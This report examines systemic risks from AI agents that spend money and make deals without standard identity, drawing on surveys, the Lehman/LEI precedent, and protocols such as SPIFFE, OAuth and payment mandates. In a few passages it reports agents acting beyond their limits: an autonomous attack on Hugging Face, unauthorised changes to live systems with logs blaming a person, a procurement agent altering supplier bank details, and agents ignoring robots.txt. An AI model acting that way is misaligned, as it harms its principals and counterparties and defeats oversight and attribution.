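# Systemic risks from AI agents that manage resources and enter agreements without standardised identity

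## What AI agents with spending power are, and which standards they lack

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Companies and consumers now give agents budgets, login details and permission to make deals with outside organisations on their behalf. No widely adopted standard lets these organisations check which agent they are dealing with, whom it acts for, what it may do, or who pays for its mistakes. It is unclear whether this gap leads only to ordinary business losses or also to systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads until the whole system stops working properly.

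### What agents do today

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describe a loop at the core of every agent. The system plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. A language model does the planning, while ordinary software turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. A program is an agent in this sense if it sends a purchase order, reads that the part is out of stock and tries another seller, but not if it only drafts the order on request. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that, unlike older software, an agent can work from vague instructions. That is much of its appeal, but it also means its owner cannot list in advance everything it may agree to.

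*Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a shopping agent that searches booking sites, compares prices with what it has learned about the user's tastes, and pays with stored card details. Businesses can use buying agents too, since AWS, Amazon's cloud division, opened its software marketplace to them in November 2026. Companies set a budget and rules, as Shao reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026). They can also restrict product categories and send certain purchases to a person for approval, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*, writes that a purchase no longer needs a human buyer. But a presenter at the AWS keynote described a mode in which a person still confirms purchases, according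 to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Migration Tools, Partner Training at AWS Keynote*. How autonomously the agents buy seems to depend on the rules each customer sets.

AI agents also negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, though firms are still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas* (2026) reports that at the AI developer Anthropic, agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 deals with one another, worth a little over $4,000 in total, without human intervention. Those employees were colleagues, so they had little reason to check whom each agent represented. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) describes a future in which agents negotiate how early to pay an invoice, with hard limits on their authority determining whether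 they may make the deal or only recommend it.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, that agents already run transactions and chains of sub-agents across organisational boundaries, mostly without continuous supervision. Reid and colleagues, who talked to marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, found more limited use. Most agents worked inside one company, and those that faced outward had strict guardrails and narrow jobs, such as answering customer questions from a handbook. Coding agents did start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel, which is the simplest case of one agent hiring another, but firms rarely connected agents on purpose. Both accounts rest on partial samples. The second fits better with the human confirmation step in Amazon's marketplace, and it implies that much of the argument about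 agents dealing with strangers concerns a practice that is only starting.

### A purchase between two agents

A firm that needs server hardware might give a purchasing agent access to a payment account and let it spend up to $20,000. The agent searches the market and finds a supplier that uses its own agent to handle quotes and orders. The two agents agree on a price and a delivery date, and the purchasing agent places the order.

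Some customers of the procurement start-up Lio let an AI agent negotiate alone on purchases in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Vladimir Keil, who runs the company. They begin with negotiations of $10,000 or $20,000 in which a person approves every round. 鲍 relays the interview with Keil in *企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* (in Chinese).

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In this deal, the firm is the purchasing agent's principal and the supplier is the sales agent's. The *counterparty* is the other side of a transaction or agreement, whether a person, a firm or another agent. A *credential* is a piece of data, usually signed, that an agent presents as proof of identity or permission. *Authentication* means checking that an agent is the one it claims to be, and *authorisation* means deciding what an authenticated agent may do. The supplier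 may be certain that it is dealing with the firm's purchasing agent without knowing whether that agent may sign for $35,000. *Delegation* means passing authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. *Attribution* means linking an action to the agent that took it and to the principal responsible for it.

Before shipping anything, the supplier would want to know:

- which legal person the purchasing agent acts for, and whether that person really gave it this job;
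- what the limit is, whether it applies per order or in total, which goods it covers and who approved it;
- whether the firm has withdrawn the permission since;
- whether the payment will go through and whether the firm can later claw it back;
- whom to pursue if the firm disowns the order.

The firm has its own worries about the sales agent. It would want to know:

- whether that agent belongs to the supplier or to someone imitating the supplier;
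- whether it may grant the discount and the warranty it has offered;
- what happens to the money if no servers arrive.

Both sides also need to agree on which terms and which country's law govern the sale.

In a sale between people, a familiar email domain, a trade account and a telephone number answer most questions about who the other party is. Agents could inherit some of those signals. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), summing up a workshop with universities, AI companies and standards bodies, propose an "agent profile" in a registry. It would record the principal, the scope of the agent's authority and who issued it, the underlying model and the provider. Counterparties would query as much of it as the risk warrants. People show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash, and a supplier selling a box of cables could likewise skip the check.

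### Four meanings of an agent's identity

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity, so the question "which agent is this?" has more than one answer. They warn that confusing these kinds leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

*Model identity* is the identity of the trained AI model, defined by its architecture and its weights (the numbers that training produced). If the firm and the supplier both build on the same commercial model, their agents share a model identity even though they work for opposite sides of the sale. Developers publish "model cards" that describe a model's training and tests, but these give the supplier no way to verify which model an agent is running.

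The *configured agent*, which the firm calls "our purchasing agent", is a model plus its standing instructions, persona, tools and credentials. The firm can change any of these at any time, and sometimes an attacker can too. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because someone can plant instructions, steal a credential or abuse a tool without changing the model.

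A *running process*, which engineers call a workload, is one execution of that configuration on one machine at one moment. Cloud systems identify these processes fairly well, by checking a process's properties and then issuing it a short-lived certificate. The certificate proves that a trusted process is at the other end of a connection, but not what that process will do next.

*Delegated authority* is what a principal has permitted an agent to do. In the example, it is a grant, backed by the firm, to buy up to $20,000 of hardware. Otsuka and colleagues note that it differs somewhat in kind from the others, since a model, a configured agent or a running process can each hold such a grant. Authority should only shrink as it is passed along. The purchasing agent can let a freight agent arrange transport for this order, but it cannot give that agent the power to buy more servers.

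Checking one kind of identity does not verify the others. A supplier that inspects the process certificate does not learn the agent's spending limit, and inspecting a valid grant does not show whether someone has rewritten the agent's instructions since the firm issued the grant.

### Why an agent is unlike a person or a company

Markets already have ways to identify participants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace them back to the legal surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed for taxation in the fourth century BCE. Today a person needs a registered identity to use the courts and many services, and a company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, which is partly why others will sign contracts with it. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent system of identification.

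Existing identity and permission systems are hard to extend to agents because agents can be copied. Suppose a firm runs ten copies of its purchasing agent, each presenting the same credential with the same $20,000 limit. Unless someone tracks their combined spending, the copies can spend $200,000 in total, even though every supplier checked a valid permission. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu add that developers can fork agents into different versions or merge them, so an identity scheme would have to track an agent's ancestry. They say it would also have to work both for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for agents that exist for 20 years.

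An agent's configuration also changes. The supplier may check the purchasing agent on Monday and deal on Tuesday with one that runs a newer model under revised instructions. Even an unchanged agent can respond differently to the same input on different runs. Many agents keep no memory between sessions by default, so the agent that accepted a delivery date may have no record of doing so when the supplier writes a week later, unless the firm has stored one elsewhere.

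An agent has no legal standing, so it cannot own assets or be sued. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter it. In August 2026 Argentina's Congress was considering a bill to create companies that agents would run, but for now a human or a firm has to be responsible for an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues call the link between an agent and that human or firm *identity binding*, and compare it to the licence plate that ties a car to its driver.

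How much these differences matter is in dispute. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that designers cannot extend human identity systems to cover agents and must start from first principles. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu think the industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation. Much of the disagreement is about what a standard should prove. Engineers have already solved problems close to showing that a particular company answers for an agent. But no current technique can show that an agent is pursuing what its principal wants at a given moment, and nobody demands this of a human buyer either.

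### How organisations identify their agents now

Practice lags well behind both proposals. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). About a third of the companies gave each agent its own identity. Three in ten respondents let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and four in ten had not worked out how agent identity should function. Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were better organised in most respects and ran more agents, but 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of other companies.

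*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) found a similar mix of methods, with organisations often using several at once. Some 36% gave agents a dedicated identity, 43% used shared accounts and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Its best-known figure, that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, needs care because it includes everyone who did not answer "very clearly", and 69% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. The survey drew 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

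The vendors' other surveys gave similar results. Otsuka and colleagues cite one by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right. In another, from the identity vendor Strata, 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports stronger evidence than survey answers, drawn from what the security firm Nudge Security observed in its customers' systems. Agents there often ran on the login of the employee who built them, so the logs showed the employee and not the agent. An outside supplier has little chance of telling a firm's agents from its staff if the firm itself cannot always do so.

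### Identity, governance and economic standards

"Standards for agents" covers three separate needs, and meeting one does little for the others.

An *identity standard* would let any supplier verify the identity of any buyer's agent and whom it acts for. Otsuka and colleagues compared ten technical and regulatory documents and found that authentication was the most mature function, that delegation was workable for a single step but unsolved for longer chains, and that no document covered an agent's whole life from enrolment to retirement. China may be ahead. Its market regulator has issued a national standard and more than 2,000 agent IDs, according to Autonomous Signal's *Agent Identity Goes National, Agent Failure Goes Public* (2026), though this is a weak source because it consists of podcast notes. Even with a national scheme, a foreign supplier would still lack a check that it recognises.

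A *governance standard* would settle whose rules apply and who can halt an agent. If a firm discovers halfway through a deal that its agent has gone wrong, it has no agreed signal to send that the supplier must honour, even when the supplier knows who the buyer is. Many firms struggle to stop agents even on their own systems. In a survey by the identity-security company Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when its session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). Some could cancel the credentials at once but needed longer to end the session. A firm also cannot halt an agent it does not know about, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises.

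An *economic standard* would set the rules for payment, reversal and loss. Even when both parties are known and the agent has been halted, someone still has to decide whether the money is returned and who bears the cost of servers that have already shipped. Payment protocols for agents exist, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu say these mostly standardise how a transaction takes place.

The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private system for settling disputes, divides the standards a little differently, according to Biometric Update's *Age of agentics prompts flurry of tools for governance accountability*. In its scheme, payment protocols cover what was paid and identity frameworks cover who acted. A new protocol, backed by Google and IBM among others, is meant to cover the terms, the governing law and the recourse. That last category involves both governance and economics.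 How the standards are divided matters less than the fact that separate groups are building each part.

### Where the rules come from

How much two parties need these standards to make a deal depends on what they already share. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. If a firm's stock-keeping agent requests more servers from its purchasing agent, the firm can inspect, limit and switch off both agents without needing an outside standard.

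Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow common rules that they agree among themselves or that an intermediary sets. The usual case is a marketplace, whose operator can admit buyers and sellers, keep the records and settle disputes. The purchasing agent and the supplier's agent can then trust the operator without trusting each other. How much assurance this gives depends on the operator's own checks. Haranas reports that in the same week that AWS promoted purchases by agents, it let American customers buy selected software without an AWS account, using an email address or social login and a credit card.

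*Open environments* have no central authority. If the purchasing agent finds its supplier through a web search, neither side has agreed to any common rules, so the sensible default is for each to distrust the other and either verify everything or decline to deal. Some order can still emerge where participants voluntarily adopt the same standards, so missing standards matter most in these environments.

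Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters an open environment by choosing to operate there, but that choice can be less than fully deliberate. Consumers already send their own general-purpose agents to companies' customer services, without the approval process an employer would require. A supplier that puts a sales agent on its public website may therefore encounter these agents even if it did not plan to.

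## Why missing standards could turn local failures into systemic ones

If a supplier ships servers to an AI agent and nobody takes responsibility for the agent's order, the supplier is left with a bad debt. A thousand such debts spread over a year would be expensive, but firms can insure against them and raise prices a little to cover them. People who call the lack of agent standards a systemic risk think these losses can also arrive together, spread to organisations that had no part in the original deals, and stop markets or payment systems from working.

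### What separates systemic risk from many losses

In 2009 guidance for the G20, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board described systemic risk as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services and could seriously harm the wider economy. Under this definition, whether a failure is systemic depends on more than the size of the first loss. A bank can lose billions without a systemic event if its shareholders absorb the loss, while a much smaller failure can be systemic if it hits a firm that everyone else uses to settle trades.

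Separate losses become systemic through connection, correlation, speed and opacity. Connection lets one party's loss become another's. For example, a supplier that is never paid for the servers fails to pay its manufacturer, which then cannot pay its own lenders. Speed determines whether anyone can step in before losses spread. In the flash crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in well under an hour.

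Correlation makes failures happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a purchasing agent, and each agent has a 1% chance in any month of making a mistake that costs $20,000. If the mistakes are independent, about ten firms lose money in a typical month, and more than 20 do so in fewer than one month in 500. An insurer could cover them all for a little over $200 a month each. Suppose instead that every agent runs on the same model, and there is a 1% chance each month that a flaw in the model causes them all to make the mistake. No firm loses money in about 99 months out of 100, but in the other month all 1,000 lose $20,000 at once. The average loss is still $200,000 a month, but the insurer faces a single bill for $20 million.

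Milder dependence between firms' failures also matters. If each of n firms fails with probability p, and the failures of any two firms have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For 1,000 firms, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about eleven times what it would be if failures were independent, which more than triples the typical month-to-month swing in failures.

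Without standard identities for agents, damage can spread once the first failures become public. A supplier that hears about bogus orders from one brand of purchasing agent, and can't tell which of its customers use it, has good reason to stop shipping to all of them. Customers that don't use that brand then lose their supplies too. Identity standards help most directly with this kind of damage. They do much less to prevent correlated failures, since a thousand agents with valid credentials and the same flawed model would still fail together.

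### The argument in five steps

The argument that missing standards create systemic risk runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents transact across organisational boundaries at machine speed.
2. Their counterparties cannot see whom an agent acts for, what it may do or what it runs on, so they cannot price the risk of dealing with it.
3. Many agents depend on the same few models, tools, registries and payment systems, so a failure in one of these reaches many organisations.
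4. Nobody can trace such a failure to its source, or halt it across organisations, in time.
5. Local failures therefore combine into a failure of the whole system.

The researchers whose work this argument draws on have different concerns. Most of the case about counterparties comes from Chan and colleagues, who compare agents to drivers. Training makes each driver safer, but roads also need traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which no driver can provide alone. They argue that agents likewise need shared external systems to attribute actions, shape interactions and repair harm. They also worry that where victims have no recourse, honest firms may avoid using agents, while criminals have little reason to hold back.

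Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, come closer to the idea of systemic failure. They list seven factors that can make groups of agents fail, including information asymmetries and network effects. Their main point about networks is that an agent can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm once it joins many others. They expect networks of agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people. In that discussion, the danger comes mainly from how similar and connected the agents are, and they barely mention identity.

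Reid and colleagues tie untraceable failures to missing identities. They argue that a log entry is useful only if someone can link it to a known agent, and that in an open environment no party may have the standing to issue identities. An agent that cheats one counterparty can then approach the next under another name.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an IMF note, gives the account closest to a financial regulator's concerns. It classifies each risk by whose actions cause it, who bears the cost, and which market failure might justify public intervention. The clearest systemic risk it lists is correlated behaviour among agents. Agents with similar models and objectives may time or route payments alike. This would put payment systems under liquidity stress, delay settlement by payment firms and cause some users' payments to fail, with little of the cost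 falling on whoever chose the model.

Agreement among these works is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Alan Chan and Gillian Hadfield helped write both *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

### How much of the argument describes the present

Agents do transact across boundaries, but not yet much. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare and often worked under tight control, as in automated warehouses. Judging by Reid and colleagues' interviews, this had changed only a little by mid-2026. But the means for outside transactions now exist. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, which lets holders of some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards authorise an agent to complete purchases. The merchant, its bank and the bank that issued the card can each see that an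 agent made the purchase. Agents can make deals at machine speed only if the principals on both sides have removed their approval steps.

Counterparties still lack information, but less than they did. In 2025, according to Chan and colleagues, agents had no way to authenticate one another comparable to the logins people use for online services. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, reports that by July 2026 standards were converging most on attribution, through identity credentials designed for agents. Compliance was uneven, and some popular agents ignored robots.txt, the file that specifies which automated visitors a website accepts.

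A supplier that cannot judge a buyer need not take on the risk, because it can demand payment in advance, cap the order or refuse it. It then loses some sales but accumulates little hidden risk. Hidden risk is most likely to build up where a firm does not realise that it is dealing with an agent. As Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can force an agent to declare itself. A consumer's agent may therefore use the interface for human customers and receive terms that the firm worked out for people.

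Shared dependencies also exist today, but most of the evidence that failures pass through them comes from experiments. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of models to power many agents, because few organisations can afford to train the best ones. To show how errors build up along a chain, they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is weak by current standards, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Nothing checked the model's work between steps, so the experiment shows that errors can build up this way, but not how often they do in business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries back, found that in early 2026 there was still limited evidence of errors spreading between deployed agents, or of agents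 failing together because they share a model. Researchers know a good deal about reliability in older multi-agent software, but it is unclear how much of that applies to agents built on language models.

Davidovic and Tourpe forecast that AI agents could herd when making payments, as algorithms already have in financial markets. Banks settle payments through the day out of limited reserves, and they count on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. If treasury agents at many companies run similar models and all calculate that paying late in the afternoon is cheapest, banks receive little in the morning and then have to settle most of a day's payments at once. Davidovic and Tourpe describe the use of agents in payments as early and limited.

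No one can currently halt a failure that spreads across organisations. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, and software registries can withdraw a bad package. But nobody has convened the operators who would have to act together if a failure ran through several model registries, marketplaces and identity providers at once. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal cover an operator would have for interrupting business. Davidovic and Tourpe explain that safeguards from algorithmic trading do not transfer easily because they rely on regulated intermediaries and central control, which agents working across platforms may lack. A badly designed off switch could also give attackers a way to shut payments down.

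An agent's actions can sometimes be traced to its operator. When OpenAI's agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the attack was eventually traced to the company. However, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) expect that an operator who deliberately covered their tracks would be harder to find.

The conclusion that local failures will combine is still a forecast. It also depends on an assumption missing from the five steps, that the sums at stake are large enough, relative to the firms exposed to them, for a simultaneous loss to matter.

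### Lehman Brothers and the Legal Entity Identifier

Banking has the closest precedent for a crisis made worse by missing identifiers. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, regulators and firms could not work out quickly how much each market participant stood to lose. A bank might have traded with several Lehman companies under names and internal codes that differed between databases. Before it could add up its exposure, it had to establish which records referred to the same company and which companies belonged to Lehman. Some of the largest multinational banks have thousands of legal entities, many with similar names, according to the US Office of Financial Research's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Before the crisis, there was no standard system for identifying counterparties that would have let a bank's chief executive immediately see its exposure to any other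 firm. An informed observer might have assumed that chief executives could do this, according to Money and Banking's commentary *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017).

The Office of Financial Research dates this weakness back to the failure of the American bank Continental Illinois in 1984. Private firms tried several times over some 20 years to set up a global identifier but never coordinated well enough to do it. Governments took over after the crisis. The Office called for a global system in November 2010, and the G20 endorsed one in 2012. A committee of more than 50 regulators and other representatives took charge in January 2013, and a foundation began running the system in late 2014, six years after Lehman's collapse.

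The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for each legally distinct entity that takes part in financial transactions. It comes with reference data such as the entity's name and address. A company buys its code from an accredited issuer and pays an annual fee to maintain it.

For derivatives, the LEI did much of what regulators wanted. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) counted more than 1.4 million entities with a code. In most of the jurisdictions it covered, codes identified the reporting firms for close to 100% of the face value of derivatives traded outside exchanges. On average, they also identified the issuers of about 78% of debt and equity securities by value. Regulators could join records from different databases and look for exposures that many firms shared.

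Coverage was low elsewhere. Even in Canada, the European Union and the United States, where adoption was highest, only 2% to 7% of eligible entities had a code in 2019. The parent companies of all the global systemically important banks had one, but usually not all of their subsidiaries or major counterparties did. The system also held only about 150,000 records of which company owned which, although confusion over subsidiaries was the original problem. Adoption and renewal rates were generally much lower where no rule required a code.

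Identifiers also have limits that wider adoption would not remove. A bank can use an LEI to confirm that two contracts are with the same company, but not to find out how large the contracts are, whether the company can pay, or whether the person who signed had the authority to do so. Better records would not have saved Lehman, but they might have let other firms learn sooner how much they could lose, and so given them less reason to distrust everyone. The Financial Stability Board's *Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* presents the LEI as a "building block" towards better risk management and the orderly winding-up of failed firms.

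An LEI could identify the company behind a purchasing agent, which would answer one of the supplier's questions. But Lehman's subsidiaries were registered companies, and corporate structures change slowly enough for yearly renewal to keep records current. Copies of an agent can be created and deleted within a day, and no company register will list them. The LEI's history also suggests that a standard for agents could come late. The LEI was introduced after the crisis and spread where regulators required it, partly because each firm pays for its own identifier while everyone benefits from a shared system.

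### Reasons to doubt the argument

Much of digital commerce grew without solving the identity problem. Email's original design lets a sender write almost any return address, but businesses came to depend on it anyway as providers learned to filter out spam and forgeries. Online shops seldom know for certain who is typing in a card number, so card networks set rules on who bears the loss from a fraudulent charge, and banks and merchants cover those losses from their earnings on legitimate sales. Fraud in these systems is large and permanent, but it has not brought them down. A sceptic can reasonably expect agents to follow the same path, with losses rising until the firms that suffer them tighten their checks or pay an intermediary for protection.

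This history is good evidence that commerce can do without universal identity, but weaker evidence that it can do without shared standards. Chan and colleagues point out that HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic, underpins an online market worth trillions of dollars. HTTPS became near-universal with the help of Let's Encrypt, a free, automated issuer of the certificates that websites need, and Reid and colleagues observe that agents have no equivalent issuer. Card payments have more structure still, since every bank and merchant involved has accepted a network's rules. An agent that buys with a card gets much of the protection those rules provide, which is a good reason to expect fraud there to stay manageable. Two agents that find each other through a web search and settle in cryptocurrency have no such shared rules.

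Scale is the other reason for doubt. Hadfield and colleagues quote most of the large figures in circulation about agents, but these figures measure different things. The smallest comes from the trial among Anthropic's employees.

| Figure | Kind of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of internet traffic is non-human (July 2026) | Measurement by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | All automated traffic, including programs that buy nothing |
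| Requests from AI agents up by more than 1,700% | Measurement by Cloudflare | Web requests, which need not involve a purchase |
| 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 | Count from Anthropic's trial | Trades among colleagues at one company |
| 42% of consumers would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category | Survey by the consultancy BCG (2025) | What people say they would do |
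| $2.9 trillion in US economic value by 2030 | Forecast by the consultancy McKinsey | Value that agents could create, which is not the same as payments they make |

None of these figures gives the total value of payments agents made across the economy in 2026, and a measured total is hard to find. Davidovic and Tourpe mostly describe product launches. For example, OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT and in early 2026 began charging a 4% fee on sales that agents completed. A fee shows that a company expects revenue, but not how much agents are buying.

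If agents still handle a small share of what firms buy and sell, firms would survive even if all the agents failed at once. In the example of the 1,000 purchasing agents, the $20 million loss comes to $20,000 per firm, which most companies that buy server hardware could bear. To become systemic, a failure would have to involve sums that are large relative to the firms' capital, or reach something other businesses also depend on, such as a payment system or a cloud provider. Low transaction volumes limit losses on the deals themselves but offer less protection to shared systems, because an agent that buys very little may still hold credentials to a company's cloud account.

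Agent payment volumes may not stay low for long. Davidovic and Tourpe write that developments in this field that once took years can now happen within months. The LEI took six years to go from crisis to working system, so if regulators wait until agent payments are visibly large before starting on a standard, they probably won't have one ready for the first serious failure.

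## How an agent proves its identity and authority, and where the proof breaks

Before a supplier ships $18,000 worth of servers to a purchasing agent, it needs evidence that a particular company sent the agent and allowed it to spend that much. No single protocol provides all of this evidence, so the company has to combine several. Engineers originally built most of them for other purposes, such as connecting cloud servers to each other or letting one website read a user's data on another.

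Nearly all of these protocols depend on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced a signature and that nobody has altered the signed message since. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody had the private key, but other evidence is needed to show who they were and whether they were entitled to sign.

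### Issuing a credential

The quickest way to connect a purchasing agent to an ordering system is to give it an API key, a long string of characters that works as a password for software. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why a key proves little about an agent's identity or authority. The key works for any person or program that has a copy, it usually opens far more of the system than the job requires, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If ten agents share one key, the firm can't tell their orders apart or cut off one without cutting off all ten. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared keys.

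Lending the agent an employee's login lets it do everything the employee can and makes the firm's records misleading. *Who's Minding the Agent?*, a post from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes an agent that makes unauthorised changes to a company's live systems and leaves logs that implicate a person.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says every agent should have its own identity. He says that when an agent is doing a task for one person, each request should also include that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both of them may do. Suppose a manager may buy anything up to $50,000 and a purchasing agent may buy hardware up to $20,000. The agent could then spend up to $20,000 on hardware for the manager, but only $5,000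 for a trainee with a $5,000 limit. If it used the manager's login instead of its own identity, it could spend up to $50,000 on anything.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that, short of time, runs its procurement agent on an existing software account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and supplier bank details that the agent changed while "fixing" data. None of this requires a break-in, because the account already had the permissions that the agent misused.

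Better credentials than shared keys already exist. In one method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the agent signs each request with a private key tied to its credential, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. NIST says that companies can issue narrow credentials that change with the task and work for only one recipient. Shared keys persist mainly because they are easier to set up.

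### Authenticating the running process

Once the agent has its own identity, the firm's systems need a way to verify that a running program is that agent. The most established standard for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). In SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, a helper program on each machine first establishes which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed. When the purchasing agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper. The helper reads facts from the operating system, such as the process's user account and software package, and compares them with a list that the firm's administrators keep. If they match, the process receives a certificate that names it as the purchasing agent and expires after an hour by default. The agent doesn't need a password to get the certificate, so it never has to store a permanent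 one that could leak.

The WIMSE project at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, extends this approach to programs that run across several systems. In their April 2026 comparison, Otsuka and colleagues rated only SPIFFE and WIMSE, assessed together, as "available", meaning ready for production.

The approach works best inside one company. An outside supplier can check the certificate only if it has obtained the firm's public keys and decided to trust them, which the two companies have to arrange in advance. Because the helper checks the software package, changing the instructions that the agent loads after it starts usually wouldn't change the certificate.

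### Delegating a limited authority

OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a person give a calendar app access to an email account without sharing the password, covers the simplest kind of delegation. In the server sale, the firm would already have an account with the supplier. Someone at the firm logs in and approves the purchasing agent's access, and the supplier's system issues an access token that the agent includes with each later request. The token lists "scopes", usually broad labels such as "create orders".

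A label like that is too coarse for a spending limit. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces it with structured data, so the token can specify server hardware, a $20,000 maximum and a delivery address. But the supplier still issues the token, so the firm needs an account there first. An agent that has just found the supplier through a web search has no account, so it needs a *mandate* instead. This is a signed record of what its principal allows it to buy or do, which a stranger can check.

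Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, set out what such a record should contain at a webinar in November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. A grant for the purchasing agent that followed her list might look like this:

- **Principal:** the firm.
- **Grantor:** its head of procurement.
- **Actor:** the purchasing agent, identified by its public key.
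- **Permitted acts and limits:** buying server hardware for the firm's own data centre, up to $20,000 in total.
- **Individual or joint:** the agent may act alone.
- **Validity:** until 18 December, unless the firm withdraws the grant sooner.
- **Further delegation:** only transport of these goods, up to $1,500.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches mandates to payments. In the September 2025 version, a shopper who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. A shopper who will be away signs one in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can buy once an offer meets them. Another record shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the shopper was present.

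A signature on an exact basket is strong evidence if the customer later disputes the order. An advance mandate is weaker evidence because it may describe the goods in ordinary language. If it covers "a quiet server for a small office", someone still has to judge whether the server the agent chose is quiet enough.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, creates a shared record of the actions a user has approved. In April 2026 the two companies contributed their protocols to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is reviewing and developing them, so both may still change.

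These payment protocols were developed around a shopper with a card. When the buyer is a company, an employee's key signs the mandate, and the supplier also needs to know that the employee has authority to commit the company. The foundation that runs the Legal Entity Identifier is working on a digitally signed version that can also certify a person's role in a company. This would help suppliers check the employee's authority, provided the company has such an identifier.

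### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The purchasing agent has found servers for $18,000 and needs a freight company's agent to arrange delivery. The easy way is to hand over its own credential, but the freight agent could then order servers as well as transport, and so could anyone who took control of the freight agent.

Suppose instead that the purchasing agent signs a smaller grant of up to $1,500 for transporting this order to the firm's data centre. The freight agent passes on $400 of that to a courier's agent for the last few miles. An attacker who takes over the courier's agent can misspend at most $400 on transport. If the agents had passed the original credential down the chain, the attacker could have misspent the firm's entire $20,000 budget.

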